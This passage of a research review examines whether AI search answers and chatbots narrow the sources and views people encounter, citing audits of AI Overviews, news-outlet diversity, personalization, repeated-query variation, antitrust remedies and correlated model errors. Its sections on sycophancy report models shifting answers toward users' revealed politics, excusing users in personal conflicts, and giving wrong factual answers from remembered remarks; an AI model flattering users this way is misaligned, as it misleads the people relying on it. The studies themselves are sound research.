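Aral and colleagues measured the variety within each answer instead of pooling many answers. Their 24,000 queries produced 2.8 million results, as they would appear to users in 243 countries. For each query that produced an AI Overview, they compared the sentences or bullet points of the Overview with the short extracts that appear under the ordinary links. A language model turned every sentence and extract into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Response variety is the average distance between all pairs of vectors:

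response variety = average of (1 − cosine similarity)

Overviews had lower response variety than ordinary results in every category, from health to shopping. Sentences by one author might look alike only because of their style, so the researchers ran a quarter of the material, both Overviews and extracts, through the same paraphrasing software. The gap grew after paraphrasing, and it remained when they used a newer model to produce the vectors.

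This is good evidence that an Overview covers a narrower range of content than the extracts beneath it, which are all that many searchers read. It is weaker evidence that an Overview contains less disagreement. For their main analysis, Aral and colleagues used the same similarity model that gave the sentence about Claude Shannon and its denial a score of 0.94, which puts two contradictory sentences only 0.06 apart. An Overview that fairly presented both sides of a narrow dispute could therefore score lower for variety than ten extracts that agreed with one another but covered different aspects of the subject.

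Wright and colleagues avoided this problem by testing for entailment, but they did not report variety within single replies. Applying the same test to each Overview and the extracts below it would show more directly whether synthesis removes opposing claims or only cuts digressions.

### Drawing on the same news outlets again and again

A system that cites several sources in each answer can still narrow what people read if it uses the same ones for every question. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Web search in Latin America*, using 1,901 news events from nine countries. They made 49,207 requests to three search engines and four AI models with web search, varying the question's language and the user's apparent location. A "local" searched from the country concerned in that country's language, and a "foreigner" searched from the United States in English.

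Their measure is based on the chance of getting the same news outlet twice when you pick two answers at random and then one outlet from each. If that chance is 1 in 50, the effective number of outlets is 50. This version gives more weight to the most common outlets than the entropy formula does.

| System | Local, within one country | Foreigner, within one country | Local, across countries | Foreigner, across countries |
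|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 24.3 | 79.9 | 76.5 | 124.0 |
| Bing | 53.6 | 87.1 | 156.2 | 132.5 |
| Yahoo | 44.9 | 82.6 | 142.5 | 127.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.1 | 11.8 | 33.9 | 13.7 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 18.4 | 34.7 | 46.9 | 118.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.2 | 32.7 | 127.6 | 48.0 |
| Grok 3 | 42.3 | 44.6 | 147.5 | 67.1 |

Kerche and colleagues conclude that language models use less diverse news than search engines, which is mostly right for foreigners. For questions about a single country, all four models drew on far fewer outlets than any search engine. Across countries, only Perplexity came close to the search engines.

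For locals, Claude and Grok drew on more outlets than Google, both within one country and across countries, while GPT-4o mini and Perplexity drew on fewer. Most people use Google, so switching to an AI model could have increased or reduced the variety of outlets they saw, depending on the model. Google showed locals a much less varied set of outlets than it showed foreigners, so locals had less variety to lose by switching.

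The low figures for GPT-4o mini may be partly due to the method, because the researchers counted every page the other systems retrieved but had only the pages that GPT cited. The figures also do not measure variety within an answer. A system that cited only one newspaper per event, but a different one each time, would score very well, although each answer would give the reader a single source.

Locals also got a smaller share of their news from domestic outlets when they used AI models. Domestic outlets made up 41.3% of the news sources that search engines returned to them, and the share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower for AI models. For other kinds of user, some models returned more domestic news than search engines and some returned less. A Peruvian who asks an AI model about a strike in Lima may therefore get more of the story from foreign newspapers, even if the model returns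 as many outlets as a search engine would.

All four models are now old, but large differences between models persist. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) put real users' questions to three newer models with web search and counted the websites they retrieved. On questions that called for comparison or judgment, GPT-5.4 retrieved 1,338 different sites, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 6,602 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 10,033. It also reports how evenly each model spread its retrievals across sites. Combining that evenness with the site counts gives effective numbers of about 550, 3,400 and 4,300 sites, respectively.

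Some models fetch more pages per question, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a sixfold difference between products that do the same job suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal, and that an average for "AI" hides most of that difference. When a question gave no hint of the user's country, the models assumed American laws or norms slightly more often with web search than without it.

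### Do AI Overviews favor popular websites?

The two large audits of AI Overviews seem to disagree about how often Overviews link to the most popular websites. Aral and colleagues found that Overviews link to the 1,000 most visited sites more often than ordinary results do. Grossman and colleagues found the opposite, with the top 1,000 sites making up 37.8% of ordinary results, 36.5% of the sources in Overviews and 27.9% of Gemini's sources.

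The two studies' findings differ less than they appear to, since both show that Overviews cite moderately popular sites less often than ordinary results do. Aral and colleagues found this for sites ranked between 1,000 and one million, and Grossman and colleagues found the largest shortfall for sites ranked between 1,000 and 10,000.

The two studies may also agree about obscure sites. Aral and colleagues write that Overviews cite the least visited sites less often. But in their supplement, 23.3% of the domains in Overviews were missing from their list of the top million, compared with 21.2% of the domains in ordinary results, which suggests the opposite. Both statements can be true if one is an average over queries and the other counts all domains together. Grossman and colleagues found that Overviews cited more distinct sites from outside the top 100,000 than ordinary search did.

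What remains is a dispute over the top 1,000, where Grossman and colleagues found a gap of only 1.3 percentage points. Several differences in method could reverse a gap that small:

- **Queries.** Almost nine-tenths of Aral and colleagues' queries came from three collections of general questions. Grossman and colleagues also included many product searches, debate questions and searches for local services.
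- **Location.** Grossman and colleagues searched as if from Newark, New Jersey, while Aral and colleagues covered 243 countries. In Kenya, for instance, ordinary results may include Kenyan websites that rank low worldwide, while the Overview cites large international ones. Overviews would then favor popular sites in the global data but not in the American data.
- **Popularity ranking.** Aral and colleagues ranked sites by how often devices on Cisco's network look up their addresses. Grossman and colleagues used Tranco, a ranking designed for academic research. The same site can be inside the top 1,000 on one list and outside it on the other.

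Location seems the likeliest of these explanations, and Aral and colleagues could test it by repeating their comparison with American results alone.

None of this explains the much larger gap Grossman and colleagues found at the top of the list. The first result in ordinary search came from a top-1,000 site for 52.7% of queries, compared with 40.0% for the first source in an Overview. Aral and colleagues weighted every source equally, regardless of position, so their result does not contradict this one.

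Citing less popular sites would make the sources more varied, but not necessarily the views, since ten small websites can all repeat the same advice. Aral and colleagues also found that Overviews cite fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones than ordinary results do, though they had political ratings for only about a fifth of the domains. This shift could make the mix of sources more or less even, depending on which side was more common to begin with.

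### Taking sides on contested questions

Unlike a page of links, an AI Overview can open with a sentence that answers the question. Grossman and colleagues searched Google for 1,000 debate questions, and 33.4% of the Overviews it returned began by answering yes or no. The questions included whether armies should use robots, whether governments should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming, and whether immigration laws need reform.

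The figure does not mean that a third of Overviews are one-sided, because an Overview that opens with "yes" may give the other side further down, and some debate questions have an answer that most experts would accept. But people are most likely to read the opening, and it is the same for everyone who gets that Overview. On a page of links, the top result may also take a side, but the titles below it can show that others disagree.

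Overviews run on a version of Gemini, but only 5.6% of Gemini's own answers to the same questions began with a yes or no. Google could therefore largely avoid taking a side in the first line and still answer in prose.

Kim and colleagues compared the range of arguments that people and models make about public debates. They collected 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in The New York Times, where the editors had invited several people to answer the same question. They had five models from different companies answer each question repeatedly, then chose one representative main argument per model. They compared equal numbers of humans and models, up to five of each, and counted an argument as unique if no other member of the same group made substantially the same one.

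Among the humans, 65.3% of main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% among the models. In a group of five people, about three made an argument that no one else in the group made, while in a group of five models, one did so only about once every six debates. The result was similar for 61 longer debates in the Boston Review (78.6% compared with 18.4%). It also held in debates published after some of the models' training data ended, so memorized essays do not explain it.

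One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models produced the argument that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers also made that argument. Others wrote about the religious meaning of purification, how cultures differ in their ideas of cleanliness, and the futility of trying to control everything in suburban life.

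The gap is partly due to how Kim and colleagues set up the comparison. The newspaper's editors presumably invited people who would disagree, so the essays are probably more varied than nine randomly chosen opinions would be. The researchers also chose one representative argument per model, which removes any variety between that model's attempts. And because they reduced each essay to one main argument, a model that set out several positions fairly could appear to have a single, cautious one. The 3.4% measures how strongly different models converge on a central argument, not how many arguments a reader finds inside one answer.

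The models' supporting reasons were also less varied. Among essays that shared a main argument, 41.0% of the humans' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. The models tended to use general principles and hedged statements, while the humans more often named a particular case, such as Hurricane Sandy in an essay on flood protection.

Users can recover some of the missing variety by asking for it. When Kim and colleagues told the models to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible, each model produced about half of the distinct main arguments that humans made, and the five together produced 73.9%. Together, the models produced 98.1% of the arguments that several humans made but only 67.8% of those that one person made. Most people who type a question into a search box don't ask for deliberately different answers, so they are most likely to miss the arguments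 that only one writer thought of.

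## How much do AI answers differ between users and between attempts?

If an AI answer carries fewer views than a page of links, the range of views that reaches the whole population depends on whether different people get different answers. Chatbot answers vary more than Google's ranked results, even when the same question is repeated with nobody logged in. Much of this variation is random, not tailored to users' opinions. Chatbots can also tailor their answers to those opinions, but how much they do so depends on the question and on the company that built the model.

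### Why two people get different answers

Suppose Maya and Tom both ask a chatbot whether their city should cap rents, and they get different answers. The difference may be due to chance, because a language model usually picks each token partly at random, and Maya might have got Tom's answer on a second try. They may also have worded the question differently. Many assistants have a memory that stores details about the user and adds them to later conversations, so Maya's chatbot may have had a note that she is a landlord. Or Tom may have said a minute earlier that rent caps are unfair, and the model agreed with him out of sycophancy.

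Chance alone cannot create a filter bubble, but it can produce the same variety figures. If a chatbot picked one of four rent policies at random for each answer, each reader would see one policy and readers as a group would see all four. Within-answer variety would be 1 and between-user variety 4, as in a pure filter bubble. But Maya and Tom would be equally likely to get any of the four policies, whatever their politics, and either could see another one by asking again. In a filter bubble, the answer depends on the user's views, so the system has to pick up those views from the question, the conversation or its memory.

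### Eight hundred users and one list of companies

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same 13 questions into their own accounts. The researchers also put the questions to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through an API, which lets software query a model directly. These API calls gave the model no information about any user or earlier conversation.

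One question was "What are some companies I might like? Please list five." Tesla appeared in 93% of the stateless answers but only 35% of the users' answers, and the clothing company Patagonia appeared in 91% and 37% respectively. Users' answers were also more varied on the eight other requests for recommendations, which covered topics such as films, haircuts and college majors.

The drop from 93% to 35% is not a pure measure of personalization. The stateless answers show how much chance matters when a model is queried through the API, but the users' answers came through the ordinary chat interface, where the company adds hidden instructions and may use other settings. No user asked the same question twice, and the study had no comparison group of new accounts with empty memories on the same interface. The search audits used paired accounts as a control. Without a similar control here, there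 is no way to tell how much of the drop came from information about the users.

The design may also have encouraged personalization. The researchers told ChatGPT users to switch memory on and invited them to fill in their custom instructions, a settings page where people describe themselves and how they want the chatbot to respond. Asking for companies "I might like" also practically tells the model to use whatever information it has about the user. None of the 13 questions was about politics.

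One part of the study does isolate the effect of information about the user. The researchers added short invented biographies, such as one of a retired person with eight grandchildren, to the stateless questions and changed nothing else. The recommendations then tended to vary even more than those real users received. A profile can therefore produce this much variety without any effect from the interface, though an invented biography may give a model more information than a typical memory does.

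Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, isolated the effect of the interface by switching off memory and chat history. Across seven systems, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the chat interface, and consistency between attempts was 2.1 points higher. Both gaps are much smaller than a 58-point drop. But most benchmark questions have a right answer, so they leave much less room for variation than a request for a list of likable companies.

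### Asking the same question twice

The answers that chatbots give to shopping questions on their websites can vary a lot even without any personal history. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (*If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, 2026) sent 117 real product questions to ChatGPT and Gemini three times each, logged out and with a fresh browser every time. The products that ChatGPT recommended on two attempts at the same question had an average Jaccard index of 0.178, which for two lists of five products means about one and a half in common. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

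Grossman and colleagues ran a similar test on sources, sending each of 100 queries twice at the same moment. The table converts both sets of results into the measure used earlier for pairs of search users, where identical lists score 1. The conversion is approximate and treats the lists as equally long.

| What two attempts returned | Jaccard index | Share in common | Variety between attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
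| Sources, Google's ranked results | 0.78 | 88% | 1.09 |
| Sources, AI Overviews | 0.66 | 80% | 1.15 |
| Sources, Gemini | 0.46 | 63% | 1.29 |
| Products, AI Overviews | 0.42 | 59% | 1.33 |
| Products, Gemini | 0.29 | 45% | 1.47 |
| Products, ChatGPT | 0.18 | 30% | 1.62 |

In the German election study, between-user variety was 1.08 to 1.15 for pairs of volunteers who searched for the same politician. Two attempts at the same Google search now differ by about that much through chance alone. Gemini's sources vary more between attempts than the results of those politician searches varied between people.

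Trivial changes in wording add to the variation. Grossman and colleagues edited 200 queries without changing their meaning, for instance by replacing "what is" with "what's". Rank-biased overlap fell from 0.69 to 0.49 for AI Overviews and from 0.86 to 0.74 for ranked results, but barely changed for Gemini (0.52 to 0.50). Unlike slanted queries, these edits don't reflect the user's opinions.

Changing the language of a question can make a much larger difference. Google's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English, according to a 2025 study by Urman and Makhortykh cited in Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026). A difference like this affects whole populations that use different languages, regardless of what each person believes.

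Grossman and colleagues also ran a small check close to the paired design of the search audits. One of them ran the 100 queries by hand from a signed-in Google profile while software ran them anonymously. For AI Overviews, the signed-in and anonymous sources had a rank-biased overlap of 0.67, the same as two anonymous runs, so being signed in made no visible difference to the sources. But the check used only one person's account and did not compare the text of the Overviews.

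### When the sources change but the answer does not

An AI search tool can retrieve different sources on each attempt and still give answers with much the same meaning. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) submitted 10,000 questions three times each to Reddit Answers, which writes replies from discussions on the forum site Reddit. The retrieved discussions had a median Jaccard index, a measure of overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), of 0.60 when the question came from a large community and 0.43 when it came from a small one. The answers scored 0.91 and 0.89 respectively for similarity of meaning, whereas answers to two different questions from the same large community typically scored about 0.33.

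This is probably because many Reddit discussions contain much the same advice. If someone asks whether to pay off a car loan early, the AI may retrieve three discussions on one attempt and three others on the next. If most people in all six recommend building up savings first, the AI will probably recommend that both times. A low overlap in sources can therefore exaggerate how much the views in the answers differ.

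Nearly all the variation in Reddit Answers came from differences in which discussions it retrieved. When two attempts at a question from a large community retrieved exactly the same discussions, the answers were nearly identical 90% of the time. When the discussions differed at all, only one pair of answers in 8,657 was that similar. Similarly, Grossman and colleagues found that when a small edit to a query changed more of the sources in an AI Overview, the wording also tended to change more (a correlation of 0.62).

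Neither result measures views directly. Goyal and colleagues compared answers as vectors, which can miss a contradiction, as in the Claude Shannon example. Two answers with a score of 0.91 cover the same topics, but one might advise paying off the loan and the other advise against it. Word overlap has the reverse problem, because it falls when a model gives the same advice in different words.

### Giving ChatGPT a political identity

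Random variation also makes the results of *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) hard to interpret. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu tested whether ChatGPT adapts to political views that it has inferred. They gave it a Republican or Democratic set of opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, without naming a party. They either typed the opinions into custom instructions or chatted until ChatGPT stored them in its memory. Then they opened new chats and asked eight questions on other subjects.

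Some answers matched the version's politics. Asked for three ways to improve America, the version with Republican custom instructions recommended finishing the physical barriers on the border, while the Democratic one recommended automatic voter registration. Asked for the world's three biggest problems, both Democratic versions put climate change first. The Republican version with memory put environmental degradation third, and the one with custom instructions left it out. But the versions' choices of news and science stories followed no political pattern, and their answers about the effects of climate change were very similar.

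The researchers asked most questions only once per version, so they could not measure how much each answer would have changed on a second attempt. The word counts suggest that it might have changed a lot. The Republican and Democratic versions with memory had an average Jaccard index of 0.24 for the words they used. The two Republican versions, which had the same opinions and differed only in how ChatGPT stored them, scored 0.23. If politics were the main cause of the differences, the two Republican versions should have had more in common. Still, word counts can miss a change of emphasis, and it is hard to attribute to chance that border security came up again when the researchers asked the version with Republican custom instructions how to improve the world.

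Getting political views into ChatGPT's memory also took surprising effort. ChatGPT stored nothing after the researchers repeated their statements ten times. It gave counterarguments through 20 messages against diversity programs and 10 about worries over vaccination, until the researchers told it directly to remember those opinions. An ordinary user's stored profile may therefore include only some of their political views.

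### Agreeing with what the user has just said

Researchers have studied sycophancy within a single conversation more thoroughly. Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, found that five early chatbots agreed with opinionated statements about three times as often as they disagreed. That does not prove that the chatbots adapted to users, because a chatbot with fixed opinions would also agree often if most of the statements matched its opinions. To detect adaptation, researchers need to compare the answers that people with opposite views get to the same question.

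Timoneda simulated such people in 7,500 conversations with six recent models. Each invented user revealed an opinion over several messages, asked a direct question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and then pressed twice for an answer. Two language models scored the replies from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The averages below cover only replies that took a position, which excludes those that only described both sides.

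| Model | Replies that took no position | Highest average for any group of users | Lowest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 8.40 | 4.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 8.21 | 0.09 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 8.35 | 6.65 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 4.05 | 0.07 |

Google's Gemma 4 never took a position. Claude Opus 4.8 took one in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users but 3% of its replies to everyone else, and those positions were moderate on average.

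GPT-5.5 gives the clearest evidence of adaptation, because it nearly always answered. It told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and gave strongly conservative users a compromise position. With no information about the user, it scored 6.79, which is fairly liberal, and it moved from there toward each side. The averages for the other three models in the table are based on fewer than 180 replies each.

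A model that declines to take a side may give everyone much the same account of the debate, which is closer to homogenization than to a bubble. But DeepSeek and Mistral had already leaned toward the user's side before the question. DeepSeek's responses to the users' last statement of opinion had an average score of 6.91 for strong liberals and 2.92 for strong conservatives.

How far the models shifted toward the user's view depended heavily on the subject. All six shifted strongly on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On climate change, four models gave strong skeptics and strong believers scores within 0.2 points of each other, while Grok gave skeptics 6.78 and believers 8.35, and Gemma declined to take a position in about half of its replies to skeptics. Every model condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathized with it. When users discussed abortion and then asked about gun control,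 only Grok's answers shifted toward the politics they had revealed.

Timoneda argues that the models' restraint on politics is a policy, since the pizza result shows that every model can adapt when nothing is at stake. A company can change that policy from one release to the next. On abortion, Grok 3 moved toward both liberals and conservatives in February 2026, but Grok 4.3 moved only toward conservatives in July. The average answer changed only from 5.10 to 4.72 if refusals count as neutral, so an audit that tracked the average would have missed most of this change.

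These invented users talked about one political issue for several messages in a row, so they probably revealed more than most people do before asking a question. Timoneda also tested the commercial models through their APIs, and the consumer apps may behave somewhat differently.

### What memory adds

A model with memory could adapt in this way even in conversations where the user has said nothing about politics. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this with real chat histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Thirty-eight American students used a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave several models either a student's full history or a short profile based on it.

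Jain and colleagues first asked the models for advice on ten personal conflicts, based on real ones in which Reddit users had decided that the person telling the story was in the wrong. Without a profile, 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies found no fault with that person. Adding a profile raised this share by 45 percentage points. The share rose by 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, but did not change significantly for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. For the three models that changed, the full history had a much smaller effect than the profile. The researchers suggest that the profile had more effect because it came with an instruction to personalize the reply. Even conversations that had nothing to do with the student raised Gemini's share by 9 points.

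A model that agrees with its users more often does not necessarily give more varied answers. If it tells all 38 students that they did nothing wrong, they all get the same verdict. Its answers differ when two people on opposite sides of a quarrel each ask about it and it tells both that they were right.

The political effect was weaker. Jain and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to propose a government policy on each of ten issues, and the students rated how well the replies matched their views on a four-point scale. Adding the history did not significantly change the average rating. Ratings rose only when the model could infer the student's politics, by a quarter to half a point. This was a correlation, and students who reveal their politics to a chatbot may differ from the others in ways that also affect their ratings.

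Memory can change factual answers as well. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) showed models a remembered remark that pointed to a wrong answer, then asked them objective questions. Accuracy fell for all three models, and the rate of sycophantic answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar problem to what memory systems save. If a user says that antibiotics cure colds and the assistant explains that they don't, a system that stores short snippets of what the user said may keep the mistake and drop the correction. Models with such memories had sycophancy rates up to 40% higher than models that could see the conversation itself.

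Both tests used planted mistakes, so they show that memory can have this effect, but not how often it does. Their results also seem to conflict with the firm answers on climate change. This is probably because companies have trained their models carefully on famous controversies but cannot do the same for every obscure fact a user might get wrong.

### Could chatbots create the bubbles that search did not?

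Search engines personalize their results little, but this is not always true of chatbots. Hannak and colleagues found that personalization changed an average of 11.7% of Google's results. In the 2020 election audit, the slant of search results did not follow the user's politics, whereas the slant of GPT-5.5's answers on abortion did. Unlike a search engine, which can only choose among existing pages, a chatbot can write a different argument for each person. AI Overviews seem closer to ordinary search in how little they personalize, though the evidence comes from one signed-in account.

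AI answers depend on the user most for questions of taste and recommendations, where a filter bubble does little harm, and least for well-known facts. Answers about contested politics fall in between, but how much they depend on the user varies so much by model that a single figure for "AI" would mean little.

A rough calculation shows how large a political bubble could get. In the student study, Claude Sonnet 4 inferred the politics of 45% of participants somewhat accurately, and GPT-4.1 Mini did so for 71%. Suppose these people were evenly split between two sides and saw only their own side's arguments, while everyone else saw both sides equally. Between-user variety would then be 2 raised to the power of the share who saw only one side, or about 1.37 for Claude and 1.64 for GPT. These are upper limits. The students' ratings moved by at most half a point on a four-point scale, so the real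 figures were probably much closer to 1.

Differences between users could grow as assistants collect more information about them. Jain and colleagues note that Gemini can already draw on a person's search history, and Meta's assistant on their Facebook and Instagram activity. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues for more personalization, on the grounds that a model trained on average preferences suits no real person well, and that developers can manage the risk of filter bubbles by setting limits. Much of what Gârbacea wants, such as explanations pitched at the reader's level of expertise, would not change which political arguments anyone sees. But an assistant that remembers someone's profession may also remember their politics, and users cannot easily tell which details shaped a reply.

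Outside researchers could check this with the method they used on Google. They would need two accounts with identical memories, a third with opposite politics and a fourth with no memory. They would also need to ask each account the same question many times, because a chatbot's answers vary so much from one attempt to the next.

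## Do rival search engines and rival AI models give independent answers?

Asking the same chatbot again may produce a different answer, but that answer comes from a model with the same training and weaknesses. For a real check, a user can ask a rival company's product. This works best if the two answers are independent, meaning that a mistake by one system doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely.

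Competition can restore variety only if people use more than one company's products and those products differ. Google and Bing show quite different pages, but few people use Bing. AI users divide their visits among more companies, but those companies' models often make the same main point and the same mistakes.

### Why most people stay with one search engine

People may stay with Google because it is better, or because it is the default on their phone or browser and they never change it. Its size may also help it stay ahead, because an engine with more users collects more searches and clicks, which it can use to improve its results and attract still more users. In their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2024), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues describe the argument that this data advantage reinforces the effect of defaults.

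*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment with American desktop users that tested what keeps people with Google. The researchers recruited more than 2,000 people and studied their searches for two weeks, according to Tech Brew (2025). They asked some Google users to actively choose between engines, paid others to try Bing, and changed the default to Bing for a third group.

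In an earlier version of the paper, Allcott and colleagues reported that asking people to choose a search engine raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points, so the effort of switching does not seem to be the main obstacle. But the people paid to try Bing thought better of it afterward, and many preferred to keep using it. The researchers concluded in ProMarket that Google is the better engine, but by less than people think. Many of the users whose default was changed to Bing didn't switch back, which the researchers attribute to inattention.

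A screen that asks people to choose a search engine therefore does little for one they have never tried. Allcott and colleagues estimate, from a model fitted to the experiment, that removing all these frictions would double Bing's share but still leave it far behind Google.

### The American case against Google

Defaults are also central to *United States v. Google*. The Justice Department and a group of states sued in October 2020 over the agreements that make Google the default search engine on other companies' products. PPC Land, a marketing news site, puts the value of these agreements at more than $26 billion a year. In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in search.

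The remedies were milder than the government wanted. In September 2025, Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser and set modest limits on its contracts for search and AI apps, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). The final judgment followed in December. Google must also give competitors access to some of the assets behind its search engine for six years, PPC Land reports.

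Both sides have appealed. Google argues that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it gave their users the best experience, and that it won "fair and square" (MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*). The government has asked the appeals court to consider banning payments for default status, according to Law360's *United States of America et al v. Google LLC*. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Google's appeal, objects that nobody has shown forced sharing would repair the harm, and that the remedies extend to AI markets the trial did not cover (WLF's *United States v. Google LLC* (2026)). The court had not scheduled oral argument by October 21, when the U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026).

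The experiment suggests that a payment ban could matter, because many people would keep whatever default they got. But if Apple and Mozilla picked Google without being paid, little would change. The sharing remedy could also increase the number of companies without increasing variety, if rivals just displayed Google's results. A rival that used Google's data to improve its own ranking would still offer a different page.

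### What a second search engine adds

Google and Bing return different results. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries on both and found an average rank-biased overlap of 0.14, compared with 0.86 between two runs of Google. Two pages of results would score 0.14 if they shared one or two links in ten, however far down the lists you compared them.

How much variety this adds for the population depends on how many people use each engine. The earlier formula for two users extends to companies with unequal audiences:

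variety between providers = (effective number of providers)^u

Here u is the share of each provider's material that no other provider shows. The formula assumes that every provider shows the rest, and that all users of a provider see the same material. For Google and Bing, u is roughly 0.86.

| How users divide between Google and Bing | Effective number of engines | Variety between engines |
|---|---|---|
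| Current worldwide shares | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| Bing's share doubles at Google's expense | 1.42 | 1.35 |
| Equal shares | 2.00 | 1.82 |

Spreading users more evenly across search engines would therefore increase the variety of links people see. The variety of views would probably increase less, because two different links can lead to much the same information.

The number of companies can also underestimate variety, because two products from one company can cite different sources. Google's AI Overviews run on a version of Gemini, but the sources that Overviews and the Gemini chatbot cited for the same query had a rank-biased overlap of only 0.15, about as low as the overlap between Google and Bing. Random variation between runs explains only part of this difference, because the sources from two runs of Gemini overlap much more.

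### Do different companies' models write the same answers?

The best-known evidence that AI models give similar answers comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. They turned the replies into vectors and compared them. The average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models, where 1 means identical.

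Some replies shared whole phrases. When the researchers asked for a description of a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both produced the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". The 50 most similar replies to a request came from about eight different models on average.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these numbers lack a proper comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of replies to different requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than an answer about religion and an answer about oxygen. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe that comparison as only a reference for the scale.

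Schaeffer and colleagues set a stricter baseline by measuring the similarity between pairs of replies that answer the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity was 0.72 when a clustering algorithm identified the pairs and 0.70 when a language model did. An average of 0.71 to 0.82 between different companies' models is therefore much less striking than it looks.

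Some repetition remains, since 61.2% of pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of Schaeffer and colleagues' pairs that expressed different ideas. But each of Jiang and colleagues' pairs came from a single model, so the result is not direct evidence that rival models agree. The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. It would be one if each model's replies were completely distinct, and about 22 if it were impossible to tell which model wrote which reply.

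The two research teams also disagree about how models respond when asked for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups of replies, one about rivers and one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label replies from 43 of the original models, 90.2% compared time to a river and only 3.3% to weaving. Among 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% of replies used the river. The two-group description is therefore wrong, but correcting it makes the models look even more uniform on this request. Schaeffer and colleagues note that time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

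People might also choose the river, since the comparison goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but didn't use the submissions, because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Other studies do compare models with people. In the newspaper debates described earlier, the human writers made far more unique arguments than the models. Wenger and Kenett, quoted in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), also found that models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do.

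### Wrong in the same way

Agreement between two models isn't a problem if both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong option.

| Data | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face's leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

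Models that make mistakes independently can still choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessers would, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People who get the capital of Australia wrong, for example, are far more likely to choose Sydney than Darwin. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common.

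Choosing a second model from a different company did little to make its errors more independent. When two models of average accuracy were both wrong on a Helm question, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if they came from different companies and 62% if they came from the same one. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even after controlling for company. As models improve, users may see fewer errors, but a second model may be less likely to expose those that remain.

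Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a group of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The number of effective votes is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18, compared with Kohli's figure of 5.79 for human annotators on the same data. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise the models' result above about 2.6 (1 / 0.391). All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

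An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. Even so, the models varied less than people do. Agreement among several chatbots is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never have been wrong together.

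### The monoculture argument

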